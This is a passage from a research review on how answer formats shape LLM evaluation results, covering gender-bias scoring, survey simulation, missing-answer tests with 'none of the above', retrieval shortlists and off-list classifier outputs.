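Gemma named the boy in free text but not when given the list of options, and Mistral did the reverse. Llama chose the girl from the list, which contradicts the plain meaning of the passage, but named neither child in free text. A cautious answer is defensible, since a boy who fears failing may still be good at maths, but caution doesn't explain why Mistral chose him from the list.

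To score the whole set, Merzlyakova and colleagues took the answers that named someone and measured how far they leaned towards the stereotype:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1

This runs from −100% (always against the stereotype) to +100% (always with it). For the questions that nobody could answer, they multiplied the lean by the share of answers that wrongly named someone:

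bias score = lean × (1 − share of "unknown" answers)

The table gives the lean on the clear questions, and the bias score and share of "unknown" answers on the unclear ones, all in per cent:

| Model | Format | Lean, clear questions | Bias score, unclear questions | "Unknown", unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Listed options | +8.3 | +16.4 | 63.5 |
| | Agreement scale | +3.7 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
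| | Free text | +0.9 | +1.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B | Listed options | +6.6 | +15.7 | 50.1 |
| | Agreement scale | +6.2 | +2.5 | 42.5 |
| | Free text | −0.3 | +7.9 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 12B | Listed options | −0.3 | +10.8 | 79.0 |
| | Agreement scale | +5.0 | −0.1 | 39.4 |
| | Free text | +0.3 | +9.2 | 66.3 |

On the unclear questions, Mistral had the highest bias score and Gemma the lowest when the prompt listed answer options. The ranking reversed when the models answered in free text. A developer choosing the least biased of the three would therefore pick a different model depending on the test format.

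Much of the reversal comes from how often the models declined to name anyone. Dividing a bias score by the share of answers that named someone gives back the lean. For Mistral, this was about 45% with listed options and 56% in free text, and for Llama about 31% and 41%. When these two models did name someone in free text, they followed the stereotype at least as often as before, but they named someone much less often. (Mistral's free-text figure rests on only about 90 of 3,600 answers.)

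Gemma did the opposite, naming someone more often in free text, and its lean fell from about 51% to 27%. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute the lower free-text scores mainly to models withholding answers, which fits Mistral and Llama but not Gemma. In free text, Gemma correctly answered "unknown" 77.7% of the time when the prompt asked for reasoning and 54.9% when it didn't. The multiple-choice prompt forbade explanations, so 54.9% is the fairer figure to compare with the 79.0% Gemma scored with the options listed. Listing "undetermined" as an option may have prompted Gemma to choose it.

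Withholding an answer is correct on the unclear questions but not on the clear ones, which the passage settles. Judging from the reported totals, Mistral in free text also gave an "unknown" answer to about 28% of the clear questions, so its low bias score came with many unhelpful answers.

Merzlyakova and colleagues also say that Mistral's change between formats was larger than any effect of option order. Their figures don't support this, because on one half of the questions, changing only the option order moved Mistral's bias score between 7.4 and 30.7.

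The agreement scales produced low scores for another reason. They offered no "unknown" answer, so the middle of the scale served as one, but the models often chose a side. Gemma's score was almost neutral, at −0.1, because equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled out the 24.4% of its ratings on unclear questions that strongly agreed with the stereotype.

For the opinion items, Merzlyakova and colleagues compared the distribution of the models' answers with the distribution of answers Americans had given to Pew. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One of the items asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical, with "no difference" as a third choice.

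| Model | Listed options | Agreement scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

All three models' answers were furthest from the public's in free text. They were closest with agreement scales, probably mostly because of how those were scored. A model rated each option separately, and the researchers rescaled its average ratings to add up to 100%. For example, ratings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three options become 40%, 33% and 27%. The public's answers are usually spread over several options too, so almost any set of moderate ratings will be fairly close to them. The scales also changed how the models ranked, with Gemma closest to the public when scales were used and furthest away when options were listed.

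### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers want a model to predict how particular people would answer, which gives them real answers to check against. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) described real survey participants to ten open-weight models and compared the models' answers with the participants' own. Three of their four datasets cover votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and the fourth has seven questions on social and cultural change. The models produced 32 million answers in all.

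The experiment compared eight ways of getting a closed answer:

- Three methods read the probabilities of the first answer tokens. One takes them as they come, one blocks every token outside the list, and one reads them after the words "My answer is".
- Three methods restrict what the model can write. It may have to name one option, give its reasoning before naming one, or state a probability for every option.
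- Two methods let the model write freely and then ask the same model to classify its text, either as a single option or as a set of probabilities.

It made little difference whether the model wrote freely or chose from a list, as long as the experimenter read a complete answer instead of using first-token probabilities. With the model and the form of the options held constant, restricting the model to naming one option raised the F1 score on the three voting datasets by 15 to 24 points over the first-token method. Letting the model write freely and classifying its answer afterwards raised the score by 13 to 22 points. On the social questions, free writing gained 4 points, and the gain from restricted choice was too small to distinguish from zero.

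Free writing was also about as consistent as restricted choice when the presentation of the options changed. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options as full text or with letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement across the four versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.76 with free writing and 0.74 with restricted choice, but only 0.27 with first-token probabilities. Asking the model to state a probability for every option worked best overall for matching the spread of answers within a group, such as women or residents of one state. Extra reasoning did not consistently improve results.

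Question format seems to affect these results far less than those for gender bias or the political compass, probably because the task is different. The prompt asks the model to act as a political scientist predicting a voter's answer, and it describes the voter in detail. A strong Republican in Texas very likely voted for Trump, whatever the format of the question. The hardest cases to predict included a strong Democrat in California who voted for him. With that much information in the prompt, the format has less influence on the answer. The experiment is good evidence on how to simulate voters, but it can't show whether a model has opinions of its own.

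### Free text still needs a classifier

Free-text answers such as "Neither of them" still have to be sorted into categories. In all three experiments, a language model did this with the categories listed in its prompt. If that model is biased towards a label because of its position or wording, label-set leakage occurs at this second step.

Röttger and colleagues checked this labelling step most carefully. Two of them labelled 200 texts by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99% of Mistral's texts and 100% of GPT-3.5's. But the texts were easy to label, because the prompts required a clear stance and 79% of the sample expressed disagreement.

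Merzlyakova and colleagues had answers that were harder to classify. Their classifier, Qwen 2.5 32B, put expressions of doubt, refusals, answers such as "both" and a few irrelevant replies into a single category, "unknown". They read random samples and found occasional errors, including real answers labelled "unknown", but they don't give an error rate. Mistral's free-text bias score depends on about 90 answers, so a few dozen such errors could change it noticeably.

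When a model has seen the answer options, simple string matching can work for mapping its replies to them. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tried to match about 2,000 model replies to the options of a personality questionnaire and two science and knowledge tests. String matching did better than the fine-tuned classifiers they built. Some replies still had no good match, such as "1. sometimes", which combined the number of one option with the words of another. String matching would be much less useful for free text written without seeing the options, where a model may express a clear opinion without using any of the listed words.

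An experimenter can test the second step directly by shuffling the categories in the classifier's prompt and reporting the flip rate.

### Do the options flatten opinions?

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over which way forced choice shifts answers, but the three papers it cites conflict less than that suggests. In one, answers become more random. In another, cultural patterns grow stronger once the constraint is removed. In the third, answers stay fairly consistent.

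In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option letter, and averaged over many arrangements of the options to remove the effect of order. After this averaging, the base models gave almost the same probability to every option, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but GPT-4's answers were still closer to an even split than to the census data on 19 of the 25 questions.

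A model can produce an even split after averaging without being undecided each time. If it always picks A and sees two options in both orders, it picks each option once, and the average is exactly 50–50. The result shows that the letter mattered more than the content, but not that the options flattened an opinion, because the main experiment has no free-text answers to compare with. The questions are also about things like sex, health insurance and recent births, on which a model has no true answer to give.

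In further tests with opinion surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to agree most with whichever groups' answers were spread most evenly across the options. Researchers could easily mistake this for political sympathy with those groups.

The evidence for stronger cultural patterns comes from *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025), which used the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions and found that models matched human cultures better when the prompt did not force a choice. This is consistent with the randomness result, although Didenko and colleagues present the two as opposites. If a list pushes answers towards an even split, removing it should make cultural differences easier to see.

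The opinion items in Merzlyakova and colleagues' experiment are a better counterexample, because the models' answers were further from the American public's in free text than with listed options. However, the two groups used different surveys and measures, so the comparison is imperfect. Merzlyakova and colleagues also counted refusals and unmatched replies as part of the distribution, which could have increased the distance.

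Didenko and colleagues report that Moore and colleagues found answers relatively stable between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They also cite the STONIC benchmark, where the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. This low figure does not contradict Moore and colleagues, because STONIC changed the content of the questions as well as the format. A model could answer the same question consistently in both formats and still respond quite differently to a described situation.

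### A distorted, hidden or missing opinion

When a model's answers differ between formats, the list may be distorting a stable opinion or revealing one that free text hides, or the model may have no stable opinion to measure.

If the list distorts a stable opinion, a model's free-text answers should agree with one another across wordings and writing tasks, and its answers from the list should differ from them. Röttger and colleagues' results partly fit this, because both models contradicted themselves less often without the options. But as they point out, a model that disagrees with nearly everything will also look consistent. Pairs of opposite propositions would provide better evidence, because a model with a real opinion should accept one and reject the other.

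Models have done badly on that test when it uses agreement scales. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that contain statements worded in opposite directions. People who agree with one kind of statement tend to disagree with the other (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too (+0.61 to +0.81). This supports the third reading, at least for agreement scales, and makes the one-way changes on the political compass look more like a habit of agreeing than a political view.

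Chat models may have opinions that their training leads them to hide. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues that this training teaches models to hedge when asked for a value judgement, and that giving them a choice between two options gets around the hedging. Some of the gender results are consistent with this. Mistral and Llama usually avoided naming anyone in free text, but when they did name someone, they followed the stereotype about as strongly as before.

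A model forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no preference. The choice should count as a hidden opinion only if it stays the same when the question is reworded and the options are reordered, and if it predicts what the model does when nobody asks for its opinion. The evidence that such choices predict behaviour is weak so far. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' expressed values had correlations below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

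*Mind the Gap* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this further. It compares a model's choices between abstract values with its choices of action in moral dilemmas, and varies whether the model may answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". But it excludes neutral answers from the comparison, so a close match could be based on only the minority of questions where the model chose one of the two sides.

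If a model has no stable opinion, its answers should change with the wording in every format, and its answers in one format should tell us little about its answers in another. Khan and Casper (2025) come close to this view of cultural surveys in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested whether cultural alignment comes from the model or from the design of the evaluation, and concluded that current survey methods have serious limits. They also showed that a narrow experiment with selected evidence can give a misleading picture of a model's cultural alignment.

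Didenko and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their 20 models kept much the same ranking across topics and roles, even where the scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The ranking also held up fairly well among the 11 models they retested in Russian and at a second sampling temperature. But the order of the two options never changed in the main experiment. In 129 of the 141 questions where the researchers could classify the options automatically, the answer that raised the score came second. A model that consistently preferred the second option would therefore keep its place in the ranking even if it had no values.

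For the mostly small or old models in these experiments, the third reading best fits many but not all of the questions. In multiple choice, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the political propositions but not on the other 39. A single position on the political compass mixes these two kinds of question, so it would be more informative to report whether the answer to each question stays the same across wordings and formats. Röttger and colleagues also recommend testing models in the situation that prompted the concern. For example, a researcher worried about political slant in the essays models write for people should test them on essay writing.

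## Lists that leave out the right answer

An experimenter can test whether a model will say that nothing fits by taking a question with a known answer and deleting that answer from the list, without changing the rest of the prompt. If the correct answer is "link to existing card" and it has been deleted, the model passes by replying "none of these" and fails by choosing another label, such as "card lost". This test doesn't work for opinion questions, because nobody knows which answer to delete.

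### Deleting the gold label

Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*. They used 1,000 four-option questions about stories for young schoolchildren and 1,000 messages from BANKING77, which has 77 intents. They deleted the gold label from the options and tried three prompts. The first listed "none-of-them" as an option. The second didn't list it but told the model to return "none-of-them" if no option was correct. The third gave no hint, so the researchers read the replies themselves and accepted any that rejected the list or gave the correct answer in the model's own words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

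| Task | Respondent | Gold label listed | "None-of-them" as an option | "None-of-them" in the instruction | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4 | 98.67 | 80.17 | 80.40 | 41.30 |
| | Claude 3 | 98.26 | 49.83 | 62.17 | 60.30 |
| | Llama 3 | 94.23 | 43.10 | 3.83 | 50.10 |
| | Humans | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Banking | GPT-4 | 69.40 | 1.83 | 6.17 | 1.60 |
| | Claude 3 | 65.75 | 0.90 | 5.30 | 2.00 |

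GPT-4 answered nearly every story question correctly when the answer was on the list. When the list left the answer out, its score fell by 18 points if the prompt offered "none-of-them" and by 57 points if it didn't, and a lack of knowledge can't explain those drops. Llama 3's score of 3.83% has a different cause. It tended to write its own answer even when the prompt offered "none-of-them", which always counted as wrong, although the same answer could count as correct when the prompt didn't offer that option.

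A model can also score well for a bad reason. In a third task, models had to choose the equation that belonged in a gap in a scientific paper. Llama 3 chose the right equation 30.31% of the time. When "none-of-them" replaced the right equation and so became the correct answer, its accuracy rose to 38.90%. Xu and colleagues then kept the right equation and replaced a wrong one with "none-of-them", and Llama 3's accuracy fell to 15.30%. It seems to have favoured "none-of-them" on hard questions whether or not it was correct.

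Xu and colleagues propose averaging a model's accuracy when the gold label is in the list and when it is missing. This penalises a model that never rejects a list, but it overrates one that always does. A program that answered "none-of-them" to every banking message would score 50%, while GPT-4 scored 36.30%.

The human scores come from only four people, who each answered 100 questions (25 for each prompt), and the stories are easy. Students in real exams have more trouble when the right answer isn't listed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

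### When a neighbouring label is a fair answer

Some of the wrong answers behind the almost total failure on the banking task may be reasonable, such as "activate my card" for the customer who found her card. *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (Walshe, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from the same dataset. The categories "beneficiary not allowed", "transfer failed" and "transfer not received by recipient" all concern failed transfers, so a bank employee might accept one in place of another. Xu and colleagues didn't have people do the banking task, so we don't know how often people would have rejected the shortened list.

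Even when the gold label was listed, GPT-4 chose the wrong intent for about 31% of the messages. Deleting a label that the model would not have chosen is a weak test of whether it can notice that the label is missing.

Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. With the most favourable prompt, GPT-4 rejected the list for only about 6 messages in 100, so a neighbouring label would have to be acceptable for nearly all the others. Walshe and colleagues report that a small model trained on labelled examples scored 93.5 on BANKING77, so the categories are distinct enough to tell apart when all of them are present. However, a label that is clearly second best can become acceptable once the best one is removed.

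Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU after trying to remove questions where another option could pass as correct once the right answer was gone. For example, one question asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but if "none of the above" replaces it, "an embryo" becomes tempting. On the questions they kept, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. Some ambiguous questions probably remained, because GPT-4o did most of the sorting and agreed with human judgements on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

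The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. This fits the idea that fuzzy options account for part of the problem, since a number close to the right one is still wrong. But Tam and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model can calculate the answer to a maths problem first and then see that it isn't on the list, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against each other.

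The banking figures are therefore best treated as an upper limit on harmful forced choice. The story questions give a cleaner estimate, at least for models from 2024.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that a model ranks the options and picks the best one without treating it as the only correct answer. If so, it can score well on ordinary multiple-choice questions and still fail when the right option is missing, because it picks whichever remaining option ranks highest.

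In one test, researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses. They then replaced the right option with "none of the above". GPT-4o chose it for 60.3% of the MMLU questions and 60.1% of a set of medical exam questions, while Llama 3 8B chose it for 18.3% and 20.6%. The models showed a similar weakness when asked about one option at a time. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right options but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones, and Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% and rejected 41.7%.

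Wang and colleagues followed this with four tests of the hypothesis:

- **Confidence.** They asked whether each option was correct and measured the probability of "yes". For the most convincing wrong options, it was 83.6% to 99.4% as high as for the right ones. But the average for wrong options included only those that the model had accepted, which makes high confidence almost inevitable.
- **No correct option.** They replaced the right option with meaningless characters and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 33%.
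- **Several selections.** They returned to the questions a model had got wrong and asked it to select every option it considered correct. Its selection included the right one 78.9% to 94.2% of the time. A model that selected everything would score 100%, so this figure needs a count of the other options selected, which they don't give.
- **Removing the tempting option.** They replaced the wrong option that the model had originally chosen with meaningless characters. The model then found the right answer 30.9% to 58.0% of the time, while guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%.

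The second test is the most convincing, because the prompt explicitly allowed the model to reject the options. The other tests are consistent with the hypothesis but would give similar results if the model were unsure. Choosing the least incorrect option is also sensible for many exam questions, which ask for the best answer, but it is a fault when the prompt says there may be no correct answer.

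Maths problems show more directly that a model can work out the right answer and still choose a wrong one from the list. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school maths problems with four numbers and "something else" as the options. When "something else" was always right, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.00% of the problems but chose "something else" on only 16.67%. The models often picked the number closest to the answer they had worked out.

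GPT-4o, by contrast, chose "something else" 97.67% of the time. It reasoned correctly less often (92.67%), because a wrong calculation can also produce a number that isn't listed. The gap was far larger on a set of short logic puzzles, with 83.67% correct choices and 41.81% correct reasoning. A correct "something else" is therefore weaker evidence that a model solved the problem than a correct number would be.

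### The wording of the escape option

The wording of an escape option affects how often models choose it. When Song and colleagues replaced "something else" with "none of the above", GPT-3.5's accuracy on problems where that option was the correct answer rose from 16.67% to 32.33%. With eleven options, the change made almost no difference (11.33% and 12.00%).

Tam and colleagues compared four wordings on the questions where the escape option was right:

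| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| No valid options | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
| None of the above | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

"Answer not found" did worst with every model, perhaps because it sounds like an error message. The familiar exam phrase did comparatively well, but its familiarity could also make models less likely to choose it. *None of the Others* (2025) points out that such options are common in tests and usually wrong, so a model that relies on remembered patterns would be expected to avoid them.

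The wrong answers on the list also affect what models choose. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models tended to pick well-known names when "None of the Above" was correct. Qwen2.5-7B got only 3.2% of these questions right on MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset.

Tam and colleagues also tested "all of the above" and concluded that models handle it better than "none of the above". When they added "all of the above" as a fifth option that was always wrong, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.990 with their original scores, compared with 0.869 when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. But when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the correlation was 0.98 and average accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 67.4%. The main difficulty, then, is choosing "none of the above" when it is correct. The experiment can't show whether "all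 of the above" causes the same difficulty, because it was never the right answer.

Training can make models choose an escape option such as "none of the above" more often. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, using questions where "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing that option more often, whether or not it was right.

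Some models use the escape option when they don't need it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models what to do in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control. When the experimenters added "None of the above" and let models write their own recommendation, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other topics. Yet coders could match most of these recommendations to a listed option. The models often combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In a sorting task, this would leave the bank with a large "other" queue full of messages that fit the listed categories.

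### Newer models

Most of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. They took 1,118 maths questions with ten options each, deleted the correct option and told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid. The prompt included a scoring rule of four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong choice and zero for abstaining. They tried to exclude questions where another option was equivalent to the deleted one.

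They also looked separately at the questions a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the full list. These are the most informative because the model had shown that it could find the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Chose an option after its removal | Same, on questions always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
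| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The older GPT-4.1 models failed more often than the GPT-5 models, which suggests progress. But GPT-5 still chose a wrong number on about one in ten of the problems it had solved every time when the right option was listed.

The size of the penalty made almost no difference. If an option has probability p of being correct and a wrong choice costs c points, choosing it is worthwhile when

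4p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (4 + c)

Guessing is justified above 11% confidence when the penalty is half a point, above 20% when it is one point, and above 33% when it is two. A model that was unsure and followed this rule should have abstained more as the penalty rose. At these three penalties, Gemini 3.0 Flash instead made forced choices on 10.2%, 9.1% and 9.9% of the questions it had always solved.

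Clear instructions helped much more. Gemini's rate was 31.2% when the prompt gave the scoring rule but did not say that the list might have no valid option. Adding that warning reduced the rate to 9.1%, and every other model in this comparison also improved.

Maths may be the easiest case for newer models. On 340 MMLU questions on mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, and 42.2% of the time on questions it had always answered correctly. This is close to the 40% failure rate that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4o when it could reply "no answer". The questions and prompts differ, so there may still have been some improvement, but the figures suggest that the progress in maths has not fully carried over to questions where a model can't calculate the answer and check whether it is listed.

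The older finding therefore still holds qualitatively, but a single failure rate is no longer useful unless it is reported with the subject and instruction tested. In particular, GPT-4's scores on the banking messages are not a reliable estimate for current models.

### Shortlists that drop the right label

In practice, developers can leave out the right label by accident. When a list is long, they may use a retriever, a program that finds the labels most similar to the text, and show the model only those. If the retriever misses the right label, the model gets a list without it, as in these experiments, usually with no indication that anything is missing.

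*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) gives an extreme example. The task was to assign subject labels to European Union laws. There were 100 possible labels, and each document had an average of 5.3 correct ones. A retriever kept the 32 labels closest to each document, but these included only 31.2% of the correct labels, slightly less than the 32% that a random choice of 32 labels would include on average.

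No model can recover labels that it never sees. Even if it selected every gold label on the shortlist and nothing else, its precision (the share of selected labels that are correct) would be 1 and its recall (the share of gold labels it finds) would be 0.312. The highest possible F1 score is then

2 × 1 × 0.312 / (1 + 0.312) ≈ 0.48

Among methods that used this shortlist without task-specific training, the best scored 0.119, so the retriever was far from the only problem. A classifier trained on a few examples per label, with no shortlist, scored 0.397.

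When each text has only one correct label, accuracy with a shortlist equals the share of texts whose right label stays on it, multiplied by the model's accuracy on those texts. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time with the full list and 80% of the time with a shortlist that contains the right label. The retriever must then keep the right label for at least 87.5% of the texts, or the shortlist will lower accuracy.

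A good shortlist can still help. Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025), in *From Haystack to Needle*, first had a language model classify texts using the full list of labels. They trained a small classifier on the model's answers, used it to rank the labels for each text, and gave the model a shorter list with the most likely labels first. They repeated this and took a majority vote over all the rounds. With an average of two labels per list, Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score on BANKING77 rose from 0.670 to 0.799. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose less, from 0.789 to 0.816.

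Most of the benefit came without removing any labels. Across seven datasets, ranking the full list raised Llama's score by 5.5 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for ranking and shortening it. Vandemoortele and colleagues therefore attribute 78.6% of the gain to ranking, although voting over repeated answers also contributes to that figure. Keeping every label avoids the main danger of their method, which is that the right label may be dropped and never return. The method dropped right labels mostly when they were rare, because the small classifier had too few examples to rank them well. Ranking still relies on the model's sensitivity to order, so a bad ranking could make its answers worse.

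A retriever also creates a particularly difficult kind of incomplete list, because it keeps the labels that resemble the text. When it misses the right one, the remaining options are plausible rather than obviously wrong. The model's confidence may not fall enough to reveal the mistake. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six video question-answering models were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, found that Jev and a similar model, Liquid d1, answered every list that had no correct choice, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87.

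Walshe and colleagues use a retriever to rank the labels, then ask the model a yes/no question about each in turn until it answers "yes", so the model isn't asked to compare neighbouring labels. In one version, the model abstains after five rejections. On BANKING77, Mistral 7B had an F1 score of 4.0 when one prompt contained all 77 labels and their descriptions. It scored 68.3 when it could go through the whole ranked list one label at a time, and 73.4 with the five-rejection limit.

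The first jump mostly reflects this small model's poor performance with the long prompt, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.0 in Vandemoortele and colleagues' experiment with a plain list. The second occurs because Walshe and colleagues leave unanswered messages out of the score. The five-label version answered 88.7% of the messages and was right on about 75% of those, or 66% of the total. The version that went through the whole list was right on about 67%. Abstaining left about 11% of the messages unlabelled, most of which would otherwise have received a wrong label, but it did not produce more correct labels.

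That can be a good tradeoff for a bank if employees handle the remaining messages. Walshe and colleagues tried the method on an internal banking dataset with 61 categories. The five-label version covered 70.7% of the messages with an F1 score of 61.5. They then allowed only the top label and required five runs to agree before accepting it. This raised the F1 score to 82.2 but left almost two thirds of the messages for someone else to sort.

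## Answers that are not on the list

A model given a list without the right label usually picks a wrong one, but sometimes it writes something that isn't on the list. Suppose the bank's program accepts only an exact copy of one of the five card categories. The model might reply "The category is card lost", "lost card", "card found again" or "I can't tell from this message". The program would reject all of these, although "The category is card lost" contains a valid label and "card found again" describes the customer's situation better than "card lost".

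### Kinds of out-of-list answer

Extra text around a valid label is the easiest problem to fix. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, asked Google's PaLM 2 to score the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. One reply contained "very negative" four times in a row, each with a score of 0.9999999999999999. Their program accepted this reply because it searched the text for a label. Such searches can go wrong when one label contains another, as "very positive" contains "positive". Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, avoid this by searching for the longest label first.

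Some answers are near-copies of a label. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-MELO*, asked models to name small gestures in video clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "Touchng jaw", which is missing a letter, and "Adjusting tie", which is only the end of the label "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie". A person can easily match both to the right label. PaLM 2's answer "negative" is harder to match when the list contains "very negative" and "somewhat negative", because it is equally close to both.

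A model may also invent a plausible new category. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) trained small models to assign topics to messages between eBay buyers and sellers. The models sometimes produced "shipping-issue" or "return-issue", neither of which was among the 112 topics in the training data. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models which of eight basic emotions a speaker felt, and some answered "pride", "gratitude" or "relief". The most common off-list answer was "sarcasm", which describes how the person spoke rather than what they felt.

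Finally, the model may refuse the task or reply that no listed category fits. In Atreja and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2 often refused to classify news headlines about gun violence. Some models rejected the whole list when Xu and colleagues removed the right answer without hinting at the change. These replies contain no label, so any label a program assigns to them has no basis in the model's answer.

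### How often it happens

| Task | Model | Off-list answers | What counts as off-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, iMiGUE dataset | GPT-4o mini | 36 of 4,534 clips (0.79%) | Any returned label that is not an exact copy |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 280 of 4,534 clips (6.18%) | |
| Gestures, MA-52 dataset | GPT-4o mini | 441 of 5,586 clips (7.89%) | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 of 5,586 clips (3.49%) | |
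| Marketplace topics | Fine-tuned, 1 billion parameters | 42 of 39,172 outputs (0.11%) | Any topic outside the 112 in training |
| | Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 100 of 39,172 outputs (0.26%) | |
| Speaker's emotion | GPT-5-mini | 23 of 300 answers (7.7%) | A readable answer that names something else |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 2 of 300 answers (0.7%) | |

An average of these rates would mean very little. The gesture prompts demanded exact strings, and the models returned several ranked labels for each clip, so they had several chances to make a mistake. The eBay models learned their labels from thousands of training examples, which is different from reading a list in a prompt for the first time.

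The emotion figures exclude replies the program could not read. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and on average 11.6% of their replies contained no readable emotion label. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 27.7%, more than three times its rate of off-list emotions.

A model's rate of off-list answers also varies by dataset. GPT-4o mini gave off-list answers less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash on one gesture dataset and more often on the other. Among the eBay models, the largest produced the most off-list topics.

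### Prompt design and compliance

Atreja and colleagues measured how the prompt affects compliance, the share of answers from which their program could extract a valid label or set of scores. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B up to 16 versions of the prompt for each of four tasks, and collected 362,928 answers. The models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but few experiments have measured compliance, accuracy and the distribution of labels together.

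The same change to a prompt could raise compliance for one task or model and lower it for another. A shorter prompt raised PaLM 2's compliance from 74.43% to 96.96% when the task was to judge how one tweet responded to a rumour in another, but lowered it from 95.97% to 73.59% on film reviews. Adding definitions of the labels raised ChatGPT's compliance on the news headlines from 89.78% to 98.53% but lowered PaLM 2's from 40.43% to 0.73%.

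A change to the prompt can alter which labels a model chooses even when compliance stays high. When Atreja and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its sentiment labels, compliance fell only slightly, from 99.95% to 98.17%. But the share of sentences it labeled "neutral" rose from 19.68% to 54.37%, compared with 17.6% for human annotators, and its accuracy fell from 46.11% to 36.21%. A researcher who checked only that the answers were valid would have missed this change and might have wrongly reported that most film reviewers had no strong view.

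### Discarding, counting as wrong, asking again and remapping

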